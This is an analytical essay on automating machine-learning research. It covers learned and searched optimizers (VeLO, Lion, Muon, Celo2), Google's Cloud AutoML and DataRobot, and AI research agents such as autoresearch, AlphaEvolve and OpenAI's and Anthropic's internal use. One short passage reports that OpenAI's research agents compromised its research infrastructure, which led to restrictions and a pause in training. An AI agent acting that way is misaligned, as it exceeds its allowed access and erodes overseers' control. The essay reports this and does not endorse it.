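Training VeLO took about 2.9 million TPU-hours. Making a job that takes one TPU-hour four times as fast saves 45 minutes, so it would take about 3.9 million such jobs to break even. Google could easily do that much training, but VeLO couldn't handle a model anywhere near the size of GPT-3, so the savings had to come from small models.

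Avoiding tuning would have saved much more computing than a speed-up. If an engineer normally tries 15 learning rates, as Metz and colleagues did for their baselines, one VeLO run replaces 15 hours of computing. Even with no speed-up, VeLO would then save as much computing as its training used after about 210,000 jobs. Google could plausibly have run that many, since its Vizier tuning service had handled more than 70 million objectives by 2024. The finding that VeLO needs tuning therefore weakened the economic case more than the finding that it was slower than Adam.

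At an assumed price of $1 to $3 per TPU-hour, VeLO cost between $3 million and $9 million. Google then released it publicly, so other organisations would have shared any savings. The project is hard to justify by what it could have saved on training at the time, but Metz and colleagues expected learned algorithms to eventually replace every hand-designed part of machine learning. This is some evidence that Google would pay to speed up future research, although large companies also normally spend a few million dollars on an ambitious experiment. It is unknown whether Google used VeLO in any product.

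### Searching for a formula

A search that produces a formula avoids some of VeLO's problems, because engineers can read the formula, simplify it and run it without an extra network. Irwan Bello, Barret Zoph and colleagues at Google tried this in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), using a controller like the one from Zoph's architecture search. The controller built update rules from components such as the gradient, its running average and simple mathematical operations. One rule it found, PowerSign, takes a larger step when the gradient and its running average have the same sign and a smaller one when the signs differ.

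Chen, Liang and colleagues, most of them at Google, later used PowerSign to train an image classifier in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). The classifier reached 77.4% accuracy, compared with 78.9% when trained with AdamW. They blamed the narrow search space of earlier work, which didn't let the software change how an optimizer keeps its running averages.

"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" treated an optimizer as a short program built from 45 mathematical functions. Its search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW and improved them with the evolutionary method behind AmoebaNet. Starting from AdamW was important because a random search through two million programs found none that performed nearly as well.

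Testing a program took up to 20 minutes on one TPU. A single search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but tested only about a tenth of them, because the software skipped any that did the same thing as one already tested. Many of the winners worked well only on the small test tasks, so the researchers tried promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times as large and dropped any that failed to beat AdamW.

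The best program still contained functions that did nothing useful, such as an arcsine. After the researchers removed these by hand, they had Lion:

$$u=\operatorname{sign}\big(\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g\big),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(u+\lambda w),\qquad m\leftarrow\beta_2 m+(1-\beta_2)g$$

The usual values are $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and the new gradient is −2. The weighted sum is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.25. Lion uses only the sign of this sum, so it lowers the weight by $\eta$, apart from weight decay, as it would for any positive sum.

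Lion stores one running average per weight instead of Adam's two. In one test, that cut the minimum number of chips needed to train an image model from 16 to 8. Lion also ran 2% to 15% more steps per second than AdamW or Adafactor. On a large image dataset, it matched AdamW's results with as little as a fifth of the compute.

Lion's results on language were weaker. Chen and colleagues trained three language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each, and found no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor. The models trained with Lion scored slightly better on average on language tasks, but the researchers considered perplexity the more reliable measure.

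Google did adopt Lion for its model that predicts clicks on search ads. Chen and colleagues don't report how much it saved there, but the search used only about 3,000 TPU-days, or 100 TPU-months, roughly a fortieth of VeLO's total. A saving of just 5% would recover that compute after 2,000 TPU-months of training. As with architecture search, heavy use of one product was enough to justify the compute.

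*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) leaves this kind of search out of its experiments as too inefficient for reinforcement learning, where each test usually requires a compute-heavy simulation. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a newer evolutionary search that also found a sign-based update rule, though the rule kept some of Adam's terms. Its test runs lasted only 500 steps, so the result may not hold in long training runs. Researchers had already published a sign-based optimizer, signSGD, in 2018, five years before Lion.

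### Muon, an optimizer designed by people

Muon, the optimizer that has done most to challenge AdamW in large language models, was designed by people rather than found by search. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024, after developing it in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

Adam treats each weight separately, but most of a network's weights belong to matrices, and Muon updates each matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average $M$ of the gradient matrix. Any matrix can be written as $M=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ describe directions and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of the update in each direction. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal:

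$$M=U\Sigma V^{\top}\;\longrightarrow\;UV^{\top}$$

If the average gradient is 100 times as strong in one direction as in another, Muon moves the weights equally far in both. Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates the result by repeating a formula that needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly:

$$X\leftarrow aX+b\,(XX^{\top})X+c\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

Here $X$ starts as a scaled copy of $M$, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed numbers. Engineers normally keep AdamW for word embeddings and other parts of the model that aren't hidden-layer matrices.

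In early 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tested Muon at scale by training Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), this required Moonshot to add weight decay and adjust the size of the updates. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, using a version of Muon that limits the growth of attention scores. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, used Muon for GLM-4.5. Both models came out in July 2025, less than a year after Muon's introduction.

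Developers were therefore willing to replace AdamW quickly when an alternative worked on large models. VeLO's failure to spread is better explained by its poor results at that scale than by a lack of interest in better optimizers. But the adoption of Muon doesn't show that these companies highly valued future research, since a faster optimizer can pay for itself in a single large training run.

### How much Muon saves

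Several comparisons favour Muon. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports that every version of Muon tested reached a lower validation loss than AdamW on language models of 287 million to 1.39 billion parameters. However, in the comparison by Wen, Hall and Ma, Muon was among the optimizers whose advantage shrank as models grew.

Khona and colleagues tested much larger models at Nvidia. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, once with AdamW and once with Muon, and doubled the batch size (the amount of text per step) for the Muon run.

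| Average test score | AdamW | Muon, double batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon's training loss was also lower, although AdamW's model was better at mathematics. The larger batch roughly halves the number of steps, from about 40,000 to 20,000, so a company with enough chips to process each batch in parallel can finish the run sooner. Muon can therefore speed up research even when it doesn't reduce total computation. In other experiments at Nvidia, AdamW got worse as the batch grew, while Muon and SOAP, another hand-designed optimizer that works on matrices, continued to perform well. An improved version of SOAP did slightly better than Muon.

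Switching also has drawbacks. Developers split large models across many chips, but Muon needs either each matrix in one piece or extra communication between chips. In theory, Muon would add only 0.5% to the computation for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, but *Dion* (2025) points out that the software available at the time made several chips repeat the same work. Khona and colleagues had to write a new system that gives each chip whole layers. *Musec* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) explains that Muon can also cause sudden jumps in the loss and uncontrolled growth of the weights, and proposes a gentler version.

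Small trials may not reveal whether switching is worthwhile. The developers of Tucano 2, an open Portuguese language model, compared the optimizers on about 25 billion tokens before choosing a combination of Muon and AdamW. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that gradients fluctuated less than half as much from step to step with the combination as with AdamW alone. But *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) finds that Muon usually progresses quickly early in training and slows down later, so a short trial could exaggerate its advantage.

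### Cheaper learned optimizers

Work on learned optimizers continued after VeLO, mainly among university researchers with much less computing power. In 2024, Benjamin Thérien and colleagues combined learned optimizers with μP, the method for reusing settings on wider networks. Their μLO optimizers worked better on networks wider than those they were trained on. PyLO, a 2025 software library, made VeLO and other learned optimizers easier to try by making them available in PyTorch, the most common machine-learning framework.

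Celo, from researchers at the Mila institute in Montreal and Samsung, needed only 24 GPU-hours of outer training, on four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Moudgil and colleagues first trained the network that updates the weights, then froze it and trained another network to control the learning rate over time. On 17 unfamiliar tasks, Celo typically reached the final loss of well-tuned Adam 1.86 times as fast. Without the learned schedule, it only roughly matched Adam's final loss. All 17 tasks used small models and 2,000 training steps, so the results don't show whether Celo would be useful for large models.

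Its successor, Celo2, reduced outer training to 4.5 GPU-hours and could train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. To achieve this, Moudgil and colleagues dropped the learned schedule, which had not carried over to large tasks. Engineers must therefore tune the learning rate again, which VeLO was supposed to make unnecessary. Celo2 also borrows Muon's method of equalising an update's strength across directions, and uses AdamW for some of the weights.

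The better of two Celo2 versions finished with a validation loss of 3.3559 on a language model with 124 million parameters, compared with 3.3564 for Muon. A difference that small could be chance. Celo2 needs more memory than Adam, and training took about 1.3 times as long in the researchers' tests because of the step Celo2 borrows from Muon.

Outer training now costs less than many ordinary tuning jobs, so its cost is no longer a reason for companies to avoid learned optimizers. But a learned optimizer has to beat Muon by enough to justify the extra memory and the risk of using an unfamiliar method in an expensive training run. Celo2 hasn't yet done so, though training it on language tasks instead of tiny images might help.

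### What leading developers use

Khona and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that optimizers in Adam's style were still the most common choice for training large language models. The disclosures of individual developers are less complete:

| Developer and model | Optimizer |
|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | AdamW |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | AdamW |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 (2025) | Muon with a limit on attention scores |
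| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 (2025) | Muon |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | AdamW; later research runs with Muon |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, current flagship models | Unknown |

None of the disclosed models used a learned optimizer or Lion. The three companies in the last row could be using either without outsiders knowing. Anyone who downloads an open model can examine its architecture, but the weights don't identify the optimizer that produced them. A company that found a better update rule could therefore keep its advantage longer than one that found a better network design.

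## AutoML sold to customers

Vizier, VeLO and the architecture searches were tools for people who already trained neural networks. In January 2018 Google launched Cloud AutoML for businesses with few or no such people. Google marketed it as software that could do a specialist's work, so its history is some evidence of how much customers wanted to automate that work.

### What customers supplied and received

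The first service, AutoML Vision, built image classifiers. A customer uploaded labeled photographs to a web page and received a trained model that ran on Google's servers. Google's *Cloud AutoML* promised a simple trial model within minutes and a production-ready one in as little as a day. IT World Canada's *Google Cloud Next* reports that later in 2018 Google opened the service to the public and announced two more AutoML products, one for text and one for translation.

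The company with the plant app could have got a classifier by uploading its photographs and species names, without employing anyone who knew how to adjust a network's layers.

The service replaced the engineer who would have chosen, trained and deployed a network. But the early users that Google quoted valued a classifier mainly for the labour it would save on sorting pictures. The Zoological Society of London had people recording the species in each of millions of photographs from wildlife cameras. Urban Outfitters was testing the service for labelling necklines and patterns in its product photographs, which its staff found slow to do by hand.

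A later version worked on tables of business data. A retailer might use it to predict how much each shopper will spend next month. Google Cloud says the software searches for good hyperparameters, trains several neural networks and sets of decision trees, and combines the best ones into a single model. Customers still have to define the problem, choose the relevant columns, correct errors and, for a classification task, supply at least 50 rows per input column, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to tabular data*.

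Customers also have to catch mistakes the software may not detect. Suppose a company wants to predict who will subscribe next month, and its old records include a column for later subscription payments. A model trained on those records would look excellent in tests but fail in use, because the payments won't have been made when the prediction is due.

### How Google's leaders described the aim

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, introduced the AutoML project in May 2017 in Google's *Making AI work for everyone*. He hoped that within three to five years it would let hundreds of thousands of developers design neural networks, something he said "a few PhDs" could do at the time. He also saw a benefit for research, telling MIT Technology Review in *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* that AutoML "could accelerate the whole field". The magazine linked the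 project to Google's effort to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. In Fortune, Vanian (2018) likewise described the launch of Cloud AutoML as part of a push to win cloud customers.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, argued for AutoML on the grounds that machine learning experts were scarce. *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018* (Hart, 2018) records his estimate that about 10,000 organisations were using machine learning in real products, while 10 million had data suited to it. Dean wanted to replace the usual data, computation and expert with data and a lot more computation. At another event in March 2018, he suggested that 100 times as much computation might replace the expert.

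That is a good trade for a small model. A cloud GPU cost about 50 cents an hour at the time, so a model that needed ten GPU-hours cost $5 to train. A hundred times that is $500, which is probably less than a specialist earns in a couple of days. For a model that costs $1 million to train, the same trade would cost $100 million.

Google also had a financial interest in recommending it. The search cost S in the break-even rule is an expense for a company that pays for its own search, but it is revenue for Google when a customer runs the search on Google's cloud.

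Dean also argued in his talk that automation could speed up research, because a person who runs 50 experiments has to study the results before planning the next set, whereas software can use them at once. He added that this requires a good numerical measure of what the researchers want. So Google's leaders, at least in public, saw AutoML as a way to speed up research while the company was selling it for other purposes.

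### Was network design the customer's problem?

Rachel Thomas, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in 2018 that Google was automating the wrong step. She counted more than 30 steps in a machine-learning project, and thought choosing the architecture was rarely the hardest, slowest or most important, and that cleaning the data took much more time. She saw no evidence that each new problem needed its own network.

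Most customers could instead use *transfer learning*, which adjusts a network that someone else has trained on similar data, using a small number of new examples. A newly designed architecture has no trained weights, so a customer who searches for one has to train it from scratch. Thomas thought a few researchers should run architecture searches and share the results for everyone else to adapt. She also noted that Dean had co-written the ENAS paper, which reduced the computation needed for a search about a thousandfold, shortly before he proposed using 100 times more computation.

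Fast Forward Labs' *Automated machine learning hype now reality later* (2018) took up fast.ai's criticism and noted that Google's publicity had made "AutoML" almost a synonym for architecture search. Cloud AutoML used both architecture search and transfer learning. Google hasn't published how often it ran a new search for a customer, but a model that was ready in minutes can't have come from anything like the NASNet search, which took 2,000 GPU-days. Cloud AutoML probably relied mostly on transfer learning.

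Google's later product for architecture search supports Thomas's view of who needed it. Google Cloud's *About Agent Platform Vertex AI Neural Architecture Search* warns customers not to expect a good result just from bringing their data. It advises them to try ordinary tuning first and to have an in-house team that knows which parts of a network to vary. A typical search tries about 2,000 networks and, with preparation and final training, costs about $12,700. Nearly matching the published MnasNet result costs about $23,000.

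Google, which sells the service, estimates that it saves at least six months of engineering time when the search space is large. If that is right, the service costs a company with several engineers on the problem much less than the time it saves is worth. The product helps specialists work faster, which falls far short of Pichai's hope of giving their skill to hundreds of thousands of other developers.

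People who built models for a living made a similar complaint. Delphina's *Why AutoML failed to live up to the hype*, by former Uber employees, describes AutoML as useful for only the last 10% of building a model. Delphina sells a competing tool, so it has a reason to find fault, but it cites a 2022 survey by the software company Anaconda in which data scientists spent 18% of their time selecting and training models. If software did all of that work instantly, a project would take 82% as long as before, which is a speed-up of

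$$\frac{1}{1-0.18}\approx 1.22$$

That saving is worth having, but a customer would still need almost the same data science team.

### DataRobot and the rival clouds

DataRobot, a Boston company, was the best-known start-up selling AutoML. Its founders had worked at the insurer Travelers and believed there were too few data scientists to meet demand, according to Contrary Research. Investors put in $320 million in December 2020 at a valuation of more than $2 billion, according to GovConWire's *DataRobot Promotes Dan Wright to Chief Executive Post*. TechTarget's *Troubled AI vendor DataRobot hit by more layoffs* gives a valuation of $6.3 billion in 2021 and total funding of more than $1 billion.

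Dan Wright, DataRobot's chief executive, resigned in July 2022. McLaughlin, in *DataRobot CEO Resigns Following Stock Sale Revelation*, reported for The Information that revenue growth was tepid, and that Wright and other executives had quietly sold $32 million of stock near its peak while about 1,200 other employees had no chance to sell. The chief financial officer left the next month, and DataRobot dismissed 26% of its staff in its second round of layoffs that year.

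Dinsmore (2022), in *Turmoil at DataRobot*, adds that the company repeatedly missed its sales targets and had to cancel a planned stock-market listing. He blames the managers and calls the product "top-notch", though he counts many of the staff as friends. DataRobot was private and published no audited accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the trouble came from weak demand. Other technology companies were also cutting jobs in 2022. Competition from chatbots can hardly have been the cause, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until that November.

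Microsoft added automated machine learning to its Azure cloud in 2018, and Amazon introduced SageMaker Autopilot on its own cloud in December 2019. With both, the customer supplies a table and names the column to predict, and the software tries different models and settings. Amazon closed a separate forecasting service, Amazon Forecast, to new customers in July 2024, but it pointed them to another of its products that also automates forecasting. By the definition used for Google's services, this counts as a move rather than an abandonment. Microsoft, Amazon and Google don't report separate revenue for these tools.

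### What Google closed and what it kept

When Google moved its older AutoML services to Vertex AI, some customers gained little time before the next shutdown. Google shut down the old video service on July 31, 2024. According to Google Cloud, it gave notice the same day that the video service on Vertex AI would close a year later. The table shows the status of Google's main services in the second half of 2026, after Google had renamed the platform.

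| Google service | Status | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML for text | Closed in June 2025 | Gemini, with prompts or tuning |
| AutoML for video | Closed in July 2025 | Gemini, with tuning |
| AutoML for images | Still offered | None |
| AutoML for tables | Still offered | None |
| Vizier | Still offered | None |
| Architecture search | Still offered | None |

Google Cloud's list of closures did not include the last four services in August 2026. Google Cloud's *Introduction to machine learning on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* still presents AutoML as a quick way to get a good model. But the services no longer get much attention. In Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), the entries for most of September to November 2026 don't mention AutoML and are nearly all about Gemini, other language models and agents. Quartz (2026), citing TechCrunch, describes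 the platform as a rival to Amazon's and Microsoft's products for building agents.

Customers seem to have wanted some automation, but perhaps less than investors had expected in 2021, which may help explain the closures. DataRobot missed its sales targets, and Delphina observed that Google searches for "AutoML" never returned to their 2019 peak. However, Google still offers AutoML for tables and images years after launch, and more than two thirds of the respondents to van der Blom and colleagues' survey said their teams automated model selection and tuning at least partly.

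The other explanation is that general language models served the same customers better. This fits AutoML Text well. The service sorted documents into categories, picked out details such as names, and judged whether a passage was positive or negative. To sort complaints with it, a bank first had to label many old complaints by hand. With Gemini, the bank can describe the categories in a prompt and often needs few labelled examples or none. Gemini therefore removes some of the data preparation, which Thomas said mattered more than the choice of architecture.

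The video closure is weaker evidence, because Google directs those customers to tune Gemini, and they still have to prepare the video data for that. Google kept AutoML for tables, which fits the pattern, because a language model has no obvious advantage in predicting next month's spending from 20 columns of numbers. It also kept AutoML for images, which is harder to explain because Gemini can classify photographs too. A small, specialised classifier may be cheaper to run on millions of pictures, or Google may not have got round to closing the service.

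Better language models are thus the more likely reason Google closed AutoML for text, but Google has published no usage figures that would settle the question. It may also have wanted to stop maintaining two products that did the same job, or to steer customers towards the one that earned more. DataRobot's decline came too early for better language models to explain it.

### What sales reveal about the seller

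Neither explanation shows how much Google valued automating its own research. A retailer decides whether to keep paying for a text classifier based on its own product descriptions, and Google's researchers could find automation extremely valuable even if the retailer stops. Strong sales wouldn't show how much Google valued it either, because customers also pay to rent the machines that train and run their models.

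The architecture-search service is slightly more informative, because it came out of Google's own research. Google Cloud says that Google's products already used models found by architecture search when the cloud division decided to sell the technology to leading machine-learning experts. A company that expected such a tool to put its research far ahead would have a strong reason to keep it private. The decision to sell suggests that Google didn't expect that large a lead from this tool, at least by then. But Google had already published the main methods, so keeping the tool private would have protected little.

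Sales figures would be more useful alongside evidence of how the seller's own researchers use the product. For AutoML, the best such evidence is Google's heavy internal use of Vizier, by both product teams and researchers. The distinction between sales and internal use also applies to coding agents, which AI companies now sell to customers and use in their own laboratories.

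## AI agents that do AI research

AutoML software chooses among options that engineers have listed in advance. A research agent is a language-model system that writes code, runs experiments and acts on the results with little human direction. It can change any part of a program, including parts that nobody listed as an option. AI companies now use such agents throughout their research, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much they use them.

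### One cycle of autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small, free project that gives an agent the code for training a little language model and leaves it to find improvements. As Data Science Dojo explains, one file prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent can't edit it, so it can't tamper with the scoring. A second file contains the model and its training code, and the agent may rewrite any of it. The third is a page of instructions that a person writes in plain English.

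One cycle takes a little over five minutes:

1. The agent reads the instructions, the code and the earlier results, and picks a change, such as a higher learning rate or a different activation function.
2. It edits the training code.
3. It trains the model for five minutes.
4. It reads the score.
5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it restores the old code. Then it starts again.

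The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{total loss on the text}}{\ln 2\times\text{number of bytes}}$$

A lower score means better predictions. The original code scores about 0.991, so the agent would keep a first change that scored 0.989 and undo one that scored 0.993. Because the training time is fixed, a change can improve the score by helping the model learn more at each step or by making the steps faster. A change can also improve the score if it helps only in the first five minutes of training, which is a familiar weakness of proxy tasks.

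Karpathy left the agent running for two days. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, it tried 700 changes and found 20 that helped. The same 20 changes made a larger, but still small, model train 11% faster. Data Science Dojo reports that the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

Others soon tried it. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran 37 experiments overnight on one of his company's models and reported a 19% gain. *Running Karpathy's autoresearch on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026) describes 198 experiments run at the software company Red Hat without human intervention. A hundred five-minute trials take just over eight hours on one GPU, which costs about $25 at $3 an hour, plus the cost of the language model. By comparison, Zoph and Le's first architecture search used 800 GPUs for weeks.

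### Was it only hyperparameter tuning?

Some engineers objected that the agent was mostly adjusting numbers such as the batch size, and that Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier trials to choose the next one, would have found the same values faster. Others told Karpathy he had reinvented AutoML. He replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch has a language model that can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online.

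Karpathy was less dismissive in an online discussion, *Any human endeavor that can be objectively verified*. He agreed that many of the changes seemed to tune existing hyperparameters, and found the models unwilling to pursue a research direction creatively. He attributed this partly to the models' ability and partly to how people used them. In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in a public contest to train a small model quickly. The agent did more tuning but also added new pieces of network architecture, some of which helped, and the training time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours.

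In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on Karpathy's code. They extracted 14 settings from the training file, set a range for each and gave every method 24 hours of training time on one GPU. Some agents could change only the 14 settings, while others could edit the code freely. The table shows each method's best score, averaged over three runs.

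| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Agent using a mid-sized open model | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent using a mid-sized open model | All the training code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary method | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimization | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
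| Centaur, a combination of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

The critics were right about this task. Classical tuning matched the best score of the free-editing agent running the mid-sized model in about a quarter of the time, not counting the time the language model spent deciding what to try. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent matched Bayesian optimization. The 0.0002 gap between their scores is not meaningful, because both methods' results varied by about ten times as much from run to run.

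The best result came from Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes every trial, but on 30% of them the language model receives the proposal and the data behind it, and may replace the proposal with its own. CMA-ES keeps track of which settings work well together, something the smaller language models did poorly, while the language model has already learned a lot about training Transformers.

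Classical methods had an advantage in this test because Karpathy had written his code so that the important settings were easy to find and change, and Ferreira and colleagues had chosen sensible ranges for them. A company trying an unfamiliar kind of layer has no ready list of settings and ranges, and a tuner can't write one. The agents also ran on models from early 2026, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

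Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues that agents do more than tune hyperparameters. Two agents ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on software that detects collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in results, and hyperparameters explained 6%. After 50 experiments, the agents' best design scored 0.985 for average precision, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.965 for designs drawn at random.

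But the 94% mainly reflects how much the available designs differed. People had supplied six networks for reading the images, and the one trained on video was far better than the rest. The agents had to choose it, as NAS software would have had to, and the best random designs used it too. Li also made the tool that ran the experiments. The study shows that agents can search a wide space sensibly, which is a weaker claim than the one in its title.

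### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on a larger scale and keeps many lines of attempts going instead of one. Novikov and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve*. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with a few other good ones for inspiration.
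2. It asks one of Google's Gemini models to improve the program, and Gemini proposes changes to the code.
3. The scoring function runs the new program, starting with cheap tests so that bad ones drop out early.
4. Promising programs go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

This method uses the same evolutionary search as AmoebaNet and Lion, but a language model, Gemini, proposes the changes instead of random mutation. Gemini can make several related, purposeful edits at once, whereas random mutation mostly produces programs that don't work.

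In one project, AlphaEvolve looked for a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors sit idle, or the reverse, and then the leftover capacity is useless. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for rating how well a job fits a machine:

$$\text{score}=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

$c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory. A job that needs half of each scores −3. One that needs 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory scores −5.25, so the scheduler searches for a better match. Google reports that this formula recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Its engineers preferred the formula to a neural network partly because they could read it and predict what it would do.

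AlphaEvolve also made a piece of matrix multiplication code used in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code had taken only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. Google says the work took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering.

At a company that spends $50 billion a year on computing, a 0.7% saving is worth $350 million. Google's scale alone therefore justifies AlphaEvolve, as it justified architecture search for the search-ads model. The kernel result was also valuable because it freed specialist engineers for other work and sped up the training of the models AlphaEvolve runs on. But a 1% saving in training time is too small for us to infer from it alone how much Google values that feedback.

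### What OpenAI spends and measures

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), its most detailed account of how its researchers use AI agents. It reports that in mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, and one in ten used more than $7,000 worth. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI's chart shows that the median was close to zero in February, about $50 in April and about $150 in June. He guesses that the jump to $600 came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that usage was still growing at that pace at the time. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported for TechRadar that the highest figure was $23,000 a day by November.

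| OpenAI researcher | Agent use per day | Over 250 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Median, August 2026 | $600 | $150,000 |
| 90th percentile, August 2026 | $7,000 | $1.75 million |
| Highest reported, November 2026 | $23,000 | $5.75 million |

These are the prices OpenAI charges customers, and its own costs are probably lower. But if OpenAI is short of chips, its staff are using capacity it could have sold, so the customer price is a fair estimate of O in the break-even rule (the return on the best other use). "Researcher" here means everyone in the research organisation, including project managers and people who build infrastructure.

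Saving staff time could by itself explain the median figure, since $150,000 is a fraction of what a researcher at a leading AI company costs. It explains $1.75 million a year less convincingly, although some AI researchers earn more than that. OpenAI probably expects the heaviest users to produce better models sooner, which would make this some of the strongest evidence in the record of a high R. Or perhaps nobody has checked whether the extra usage is worth it, especially when usage can double in a month.

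OpenAI also reports that its agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. It converts the agents' total running time into eight-hour days and compares that with the staff's working time. The ratio was below one until June. Because it measures hours rather than results, three agents that each run for eight hours count as three days of work even if a researcher throws away everything they produce. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* also notes that the ratio doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

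Success rates are more useful. OpenAI used software to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates rose between January and July, but on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successes. Udinmwen reports that by November agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex programming for inference (running finished models).

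Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But they also had far more computing power, so the whole increase can't be credited to the agents. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People still decided which questions to study and which results to pursue.

Some costs of research agents don't appear in the daily spending. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Research agents need security work that a service for tuning learning rates doesn't, so E in the break-even rule has to include monitoring, secure computing environments and occasional pauses in training.

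### The intern and the researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, an MIT Technology Review article, that the company called the second goal its "North Star" for the next few years.

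OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first deadline, for a "research intern". The company uses the term for a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements and did not publish a pass mark. Its definition would fit a system that completes half of such tasks as well as one that completes nearly all of them.

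The automated researcher could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, according to Fortune (2026). Setting questions is the first step of the research loop, which AutoML had always left to people. OpenAI still describes a system that works under human supervision, so reaching the 2028 goal would not necessarily automate the whole loop.

Google's leaders hoped in 2017 that AutoML would speed up research, but they set no date for automating the researcher. OpenAI has made doing so a central goal and given a deadline that outsiders can hold it to. Announcing such a goal takes little effort and may help to attract investors and staff, but the usage figures show that the company is also acting on it.

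### Anthropic's figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts only the lines added to its production code that it can trace to Claude, which misses some of Claude's work. The count also leaves out scripts and experimental code, and the company's leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include those. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, because ten lines that an engineer spent a week working out count the same as any other ten.

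The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, it asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its newest model than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks this estimate is also too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Human review of all this code has also become a bottleneck.

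The evidence is stronger for well-defined experiments. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible, in a loop much like Karpathy's. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

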